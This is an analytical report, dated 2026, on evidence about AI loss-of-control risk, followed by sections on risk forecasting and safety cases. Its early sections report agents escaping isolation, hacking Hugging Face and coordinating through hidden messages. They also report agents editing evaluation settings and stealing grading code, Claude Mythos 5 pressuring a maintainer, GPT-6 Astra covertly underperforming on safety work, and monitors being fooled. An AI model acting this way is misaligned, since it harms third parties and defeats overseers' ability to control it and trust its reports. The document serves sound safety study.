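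1. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI provided so that they could install programs. By late May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.
2. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised version of Artifactory offline and rebuilt it. On 8 July, the agents started writing messages in the names of its directories.
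3. More than 50 agents found this new message board within hours. Eventually about 1,200 used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They shared tools and passwords and gave one another jobs, and a single agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments.
4. By 10 July, an agent had found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Another agent used them, along with several security flaws, to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.

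METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

The break-in undermines the part of the companies' plans that relies on isolating AI systems. OpenAI had one barrier between the agents and another between the agents and the internet, but both depended on Artifactory, so they were not the independent safeguards that defence in depth needs. In early July, OpenAI closed the first route without changing the agents' behavior, and the agents found another route within days.

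Testing did badly too. Agents found ways to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their own work. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and took private grading code. A model that can change its own test can undermine every later step of a safety framework.

Monitoring was also far too slow. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents were breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised. OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face and spend only a few days in its offices. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

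People disagree about how alarming all this was. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. The agents' coordination supports her view, since they divided up work and some accepted failure in their own task to benefit the group. On the other hand, they were trying to get a better score, and OpenAI had weakened their safeguards and apparently given many of them tasks they couldn't do. An AI takeover would require agents to keep what they had gained while people tried to remove them, and this incident didn't test whether they could.

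OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter isolation, less internet access and a faster response to alerts. METR proposes that companies also log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be allowed to run the models involved and study their training data. The July investigation described in detail what the agents did, but finding out why their training had produced such behavior would require much of that access.

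### A British test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports no resulting harm.

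*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario with changes. The model may have attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise, so the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

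Mythos 5 could apparently recognise the harm but often attacked anyway, which undermines the idea that a company can make a model safe by teaching it good principles. A developer who tested the model's values by asking it questions would have got reassuring answers. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

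The safeguards were off during the test, so it doesn't show that they would have failed on the released model. But companies increasingly use their models for research, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers have, and in that use the model's own behavior matters more.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate may not mean their values had improved.

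### Covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra

The companies' plan to use AI for safety research would be undermined if a model deliberately did the work badly without admitting it. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did something close to this.

OpenAI's staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing safety research. To test whether the subject mattered, they gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in both. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause.

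Astra's lower performance coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor so that researchers can build a better monitor. OpenAI thinks Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. After a refusal, a researcher knows to explain the purpose or use another model. If the model quietly does poor work, the researcher may conclude that a promising idea has failed and drop it.

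OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, so the result is also evidence against monitoring. Monitors are better suited to detecting a forbidden action, such as an attempt to access the internet, than code that could have been better. The companies' plans need to handle both kinds of problem.

In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, Astra behaved far better than Sol. OpenAI seems to have made real progress on the behavior that had just embarrassed it, but Astra had a problem that its predecessor lacked. A good result on one kind of misbehavior is evidently a poor predictor of results on others.

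### How well monitoring works

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), an outside review by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to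 people.

Fifty cases a week is few enough for people to examine properly, which is encouraging. But these figures show only what the monitors caught. A harmful action that nobody noticed would be counted among the decisions that looked fine, and some of the 21,000 blocked decisions were probably harmless.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model to find out what the monitors miss, and managed to disable or fool them with modest effort. However, METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

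This supports monitoring as a safeguard for now, but only while models keep planning in readable text and don't learn to hide their plans. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, already looks worse in this respect. Its safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that it was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was evaluating it.

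### Improvements and disclosures

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Quick repairs like this support the view that companies can fix problems as they come up, if each problem is visible and does little damage before someone fixes it.

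Companies have also disclosed much that made them look bad. OpenAI published Astra's poor work on safety research, and Anthropic revealed the gap in its filters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he was sceptical of these reports at first, but that Anthropic was disclosing a lot it didn't have to, some of it alarming. The August report left him moderately more positive, because he would have expected at least as many mistakes and didn't expect the company to admit them all.

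More reported problems can mean that models are getting worse, or that companies are looking harder and being more honest. A company with no reported problems might just not be looking, so counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies. Disclosure is good evidence that companies are carrying out one part of the plan, which is to notice failures and learn from them. It is weaker evidence about prevention, because OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered some of their reported problems long after they had begun.

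Anthropic also reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that went to research done by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The 12% figure suggests that safety work could grow if AI-driven research does, although most of the computing power still goes to other work.

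### AI as a safety researcher

The most encouraging evidence that AI can do safety research well comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that did alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

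These results support automated alignment research, at least for problems that people can already measure. If researchers have a reliable test for sycophancy, an agent can try one method after another and keep whatever improves the score. Beating experienced people at this is impressive and could free them for harder questions. But nobody can yet measure the most worrying failures, such as a hidden goal that affects a model's behavior only when it has clear evidence that nobody is watching. The agents also worked on small models, and a method that fixes a small model may not work on a much more capable one.

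Without a reliable score for research ideas, someone has to judge which are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' judgments 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. The human figure is well below 100%, which shows that experts often disagree about which proposals are promising.

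Newer models have done no better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). With so few pairs, the below-chance score could easily be bad luck. But models had improved a great deal at programming and mathematics since August, and their scores on this test showed no sign of similar progress. This fits METR's finding that models' judgment lags behind their other abilities.

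This weakens the case for handing safety research over to AI, because someone has to choose the direction and recognise a bad result. People can do that while AI runs the experiments. By August, though, Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. As that share grows, each person will have more AI-made decisions to check and less time for each.

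The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in have already had to work this way. Reading all the material themselves in the time available would have been "completely infeasible", so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. The main problem they noticed was that their AI analysis often accepted the rogue agents' explanations, which Wijk described as "very credulous".

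## Observations that would settle the disagreements

Future events could settle how dangerous AI is, though more argument seems unlikely to. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger and asked them which events would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

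### Two groups that understood each other

Eleven participants were worried about AI and were either safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

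The worried group and the sceptics forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that ruled billions of living people forever would not count. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the narrow definition isn't the main reason they disagree.

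Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, because each side could state the other's best arguments. They also agreed on a lot. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm in the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making people miserable. Much of the dispute is instead about speed. The worried group expected AI to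 replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

The worried participants also gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples of dangerous behavior. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, because precedent is against them. Another agreed but said long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough. If the second reader is right, worried experts need better evidence more than better explanations.

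### Which questions are worth answering

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for informative events and turned 37 of them into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. An informative question needs an uncertain answer, and the answer has to change someone's estimate of the risk. "Value of information" combines the two in one number:

V = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

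D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Here U is the catastrophe, C is the event in the question, and P(U|C) is the person's estimate of the probability of U if C happens. D measures how far the estimate moves from p to q, and is zero if it doesn't change. The logarithms are base 10.

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI learned to do this by then and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The formula gives the question of whether it will a value of 0.0045. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so this one provides about 2% of the most she could learn.

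Few of the real questions did better. One, about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, was worth 8.9% of the maximum to the median worried participant but almost nothing to the median sceptic. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most valuable to the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, worth 2.4%. For the sceptics it was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, worth 1.2%. Among these questions, each side most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense because those people would presumably have a good reason, but the questions don't specify what it might be.

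People with very low risk estimates also can't consistently expect new evidence to raise those estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to their estimate rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The question that narrowed the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, on average, learning the answer would reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points between a sceptic and a worried participant by only about 1.2 points.

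### What has happened since 2023

The table gives median answers for six of the questions, with the worried group's figure first:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few others as famous | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Happened |
| A developer tries to disable its own costly model after the model seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Arguable |
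| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Open |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | Open |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | Open, with only a voluntary federal scheme |
| At least 15% of Americans name AI as the country's top problem | 5% / 5% | 25% / 0.13% | Open, at about 1% in September |

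AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 seems to settle the mathematics question, although a panel makes the formal decision. The sceptics had given this outcome twice the chance that the worried group did, so they forecast this question better. But neither group had expected the answer to matter much, so it does little to settle their disagreement. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, for example, would be 0.12% with such a proof and 0.10% without one.

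The question about disabling a model is harder to judge. Its list of power-seeking behavior includes hacking that nobody ordered, and OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, in use, so it is debatable whether stopping the agents counts as trying to disable the system.

In spring 2026, METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The finding brought METR closer to answering its own question, but starting such a deployment is still well short of surviving outside the company while people try to shut the agents down.

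Participants' predictions about what would change their estimates are also only a rough guide. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because of new attention from policymakers.

### How much evidence would close the gap

Odds make the size of the disagreement clearer. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012, so the worried group's odds were about 208 times the sceptics'. New evidence that is n times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't multiplies a person's odds by n.

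Suppose the sceptics see several independent things, each five times likelier if the worried group is right about the catastrophe:

| Observations | Sceptics' odds | Sceptics' probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 43% |

They would need log 208 / log 5, or about 3.3, independent observations to reach the worried group's 20%, which means four in practice. Independence is a demanding condition, since two break-ins by agents from the same training run would count as little more than one.

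The calculation also assumes that the worried group stays at 20%. If its members interpreted the first observation the same way as the sceptics, their odds would also rise fivefold, giving a probability of 56%, and the two groups' odds would still differ by a factor of 208. Evidence can bring the groups together only if they interpret it differently, as seems to be the case with the METR question. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median worried participant would stay at 25%. A few worried participants would even feel reassured, because someone had caught the problem in time.

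Good news would change minds much more slowly. If 2030 passes without such a finding, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. Lowering an estimate from 20% to 0.12% would take roughly 44 independent pieces of good news of that strength.

The dispute about speed should be easier to settle. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions about slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Passing 50% across the field would be strong evidence against the expectation that humans will stay in charge until 2450, but it would not show that catastrophe will follow.

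The most useful evidence that informed people underrate the danger would be serious harm that arrives sooner or more often than they forecast. If AI runs power grids and hospitals for years and causes less harm than these people forecast, that would be evidence that they overrate the danger, at least from accidents.

### Better tests of public awareness

The claim that most people do not see where AI is heading is the easiest of the three to test. Pollsters could ask a random sample of the public and a group of experts to mark the same statements true or false, such as "An AI system has helped to prove a famous unsolved theorem" (true) and "AI can now do every office job without supervision" (false). The false statements need to include exaggerations so that people who believe every dramatic claim about AI do not get a perfect score.

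It also needs a correction for guessing. If 60% of people get a true-or-false question right, and those who don't know the answer guess at random, only 20% know it (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The claim would look right if most people didn't know about things AI had been doing for a year while experts did, and wrong, at least as a claim about the present, if most people knew.

Pollsters would have to repeat the test with the same wording, question order and recruitment method. With samples of 1,000, a change between two polls is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about four percentage points.

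Pollsters should also collect forecasts that can be checked within a year or two. LEAP already does this, but its public panelists are unusually experienced forecasters. A new random sample of the public would be a fairer test, and researchers could compare its accuracy with that of experts and of forecasts that simply extend past trends.

The date when AI can reliably manage eight-hour software tasks could be very informative about whether the public or experts better predict AI progress. LEAP's median public participant expected this in 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts. If it happens in 2028, the public's forecast will have been off by nine years and the experts' by two. If it takes until 2037, the public's forecast will have been more accurate.

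### What interest rates reveal

People also reveal what they expect by how much they save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has little reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many investors held either belief, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. A simplified version of the theory is:

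r ≈ ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and p is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. The economists have in mind growth above 30% a year, so if investors firmly expected it, the rise in interest rates would be obvious. They also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth.

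In their original online post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either advanced AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) favored the first explanation, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 as evidence against early AGI.

Low interest rates suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth or imminent extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that investors reject the worried group's estimate of a 20% extinction risk by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that risk is about 0.3% a year. If investors fully shared the estimate, the formula implies that interest rates would be only 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference that changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide.

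The link between growth and interest rates is in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings medical treatments nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to people who own risky assets while everyone else, expecting to be poorer, saves in safe bonds.

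Recent data don't fit the simple theory well. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In the simple model with γ at 2, the fall after an average release would mean that investors had cut their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points.

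It would be odd if good news about AI progress made investors expect less growth, and in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron doubt that it has this effect. Their alternative explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, is that faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. They also cite a follow-up in which Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

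Bond prices therefore suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show whether investors expect it to go well. Company spending is similarly hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues note that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. That could reflect strong confidence in rapid progress, but a company may also spend heavily because it fears what would happen if a rival developed advanced AI first.

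### What would show that a plan works

A single reliable plan would refute the claim that nobody has one. The strongest evidence of such a plan would start with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might argue that its coding agents can't cause a catastrophe, based on three claims specific enough for others to challenge: the agents can't reach outside computers, monitors would catch them if they tried, and staff could then stop them in time.

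A fair attack needs outsiders with full access, enough time and a reason to succeed, such as a payment for every flaw they find. The company should also say in advance which results would make it withdraw the case. The METR researcher who disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort ran a small version of this test. If Anthropic strengthened the monitors and a new team then failed to defeat them, that would be evidence of improvement.

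Failed attacks provide only limited evidence of safety. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). A rate that low may be reassuring about a single attacker, but Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month. A safety case for systems on that scale also needs reasons to think an attack can't succeed, such as a physical limit on what the agents can reach.

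Thresholds are harder to test because they matter most when obeying them would lose a company money. The best evidence would be a company setting a limit in writing, finding that a finished model exceeds it, and holding the model back while a rival sells something similar. OpenAI's handling of Astra came closest, but the company paused only some of its training and released the model within a month. Redefining a threshold as models approach it counts against a plan, unless outsiders agree that the new definition is better. A threshold that has never stopped anything is weak evidence for or against a plan, since the models may have been safe.

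Companies and governments can rehearse emergency responses at any time. In a useful drill, outsiders would release a harmless agent that behaved as if it had escaped, without warning the staff on duty. They would time how long people took to notice the agent, find its copies, shut them down and reach the right official abroad. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, but its agents broke into systems for two months in 2026 before anyone noticed. Repeatedly meeting that target in unannounced drills would be much better evidence of readiness than having set it.

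Rates of serious misbehaviour should also fall as models become more capable. Companies would have to measure these rates on the same tasks each time. They would also have to count incidents, because a new model that misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks causes five times as many incidents. And they would have to show that the model behaves just as well when it believes nobody is testing it, because Claude models that attacked less often in the British test also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Falling rates in ordinary work, confirmed by people outside the company, would count strongly against the claim that nobody has a reliable plan for loss of control. Rising rates, or rates that fall only in tests that models can recognise, would support that claim.

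### What nobody can test in advance

At the same 95% standard, even ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26%. The risk also changes with each new model, so a safe decade with weaker systems is poor evidence about the risk in the next decade.

The hardest thing to test is how an AI will behave when it really could defeat everyone who might stop it. Before that point, a model that seeks power and one that doesn't may both have good reason to cooperate. Researchers can imitate the situation by giving a capable model weaker supervisors and an apparent chance to escape, then checking whether the supervisors catch what it does. Failure to catch it would be a clear warning, but if the supervisors succeed, people still have to judge whether the model believed the chance was real and whether the same methods will work on a much more capable future model.
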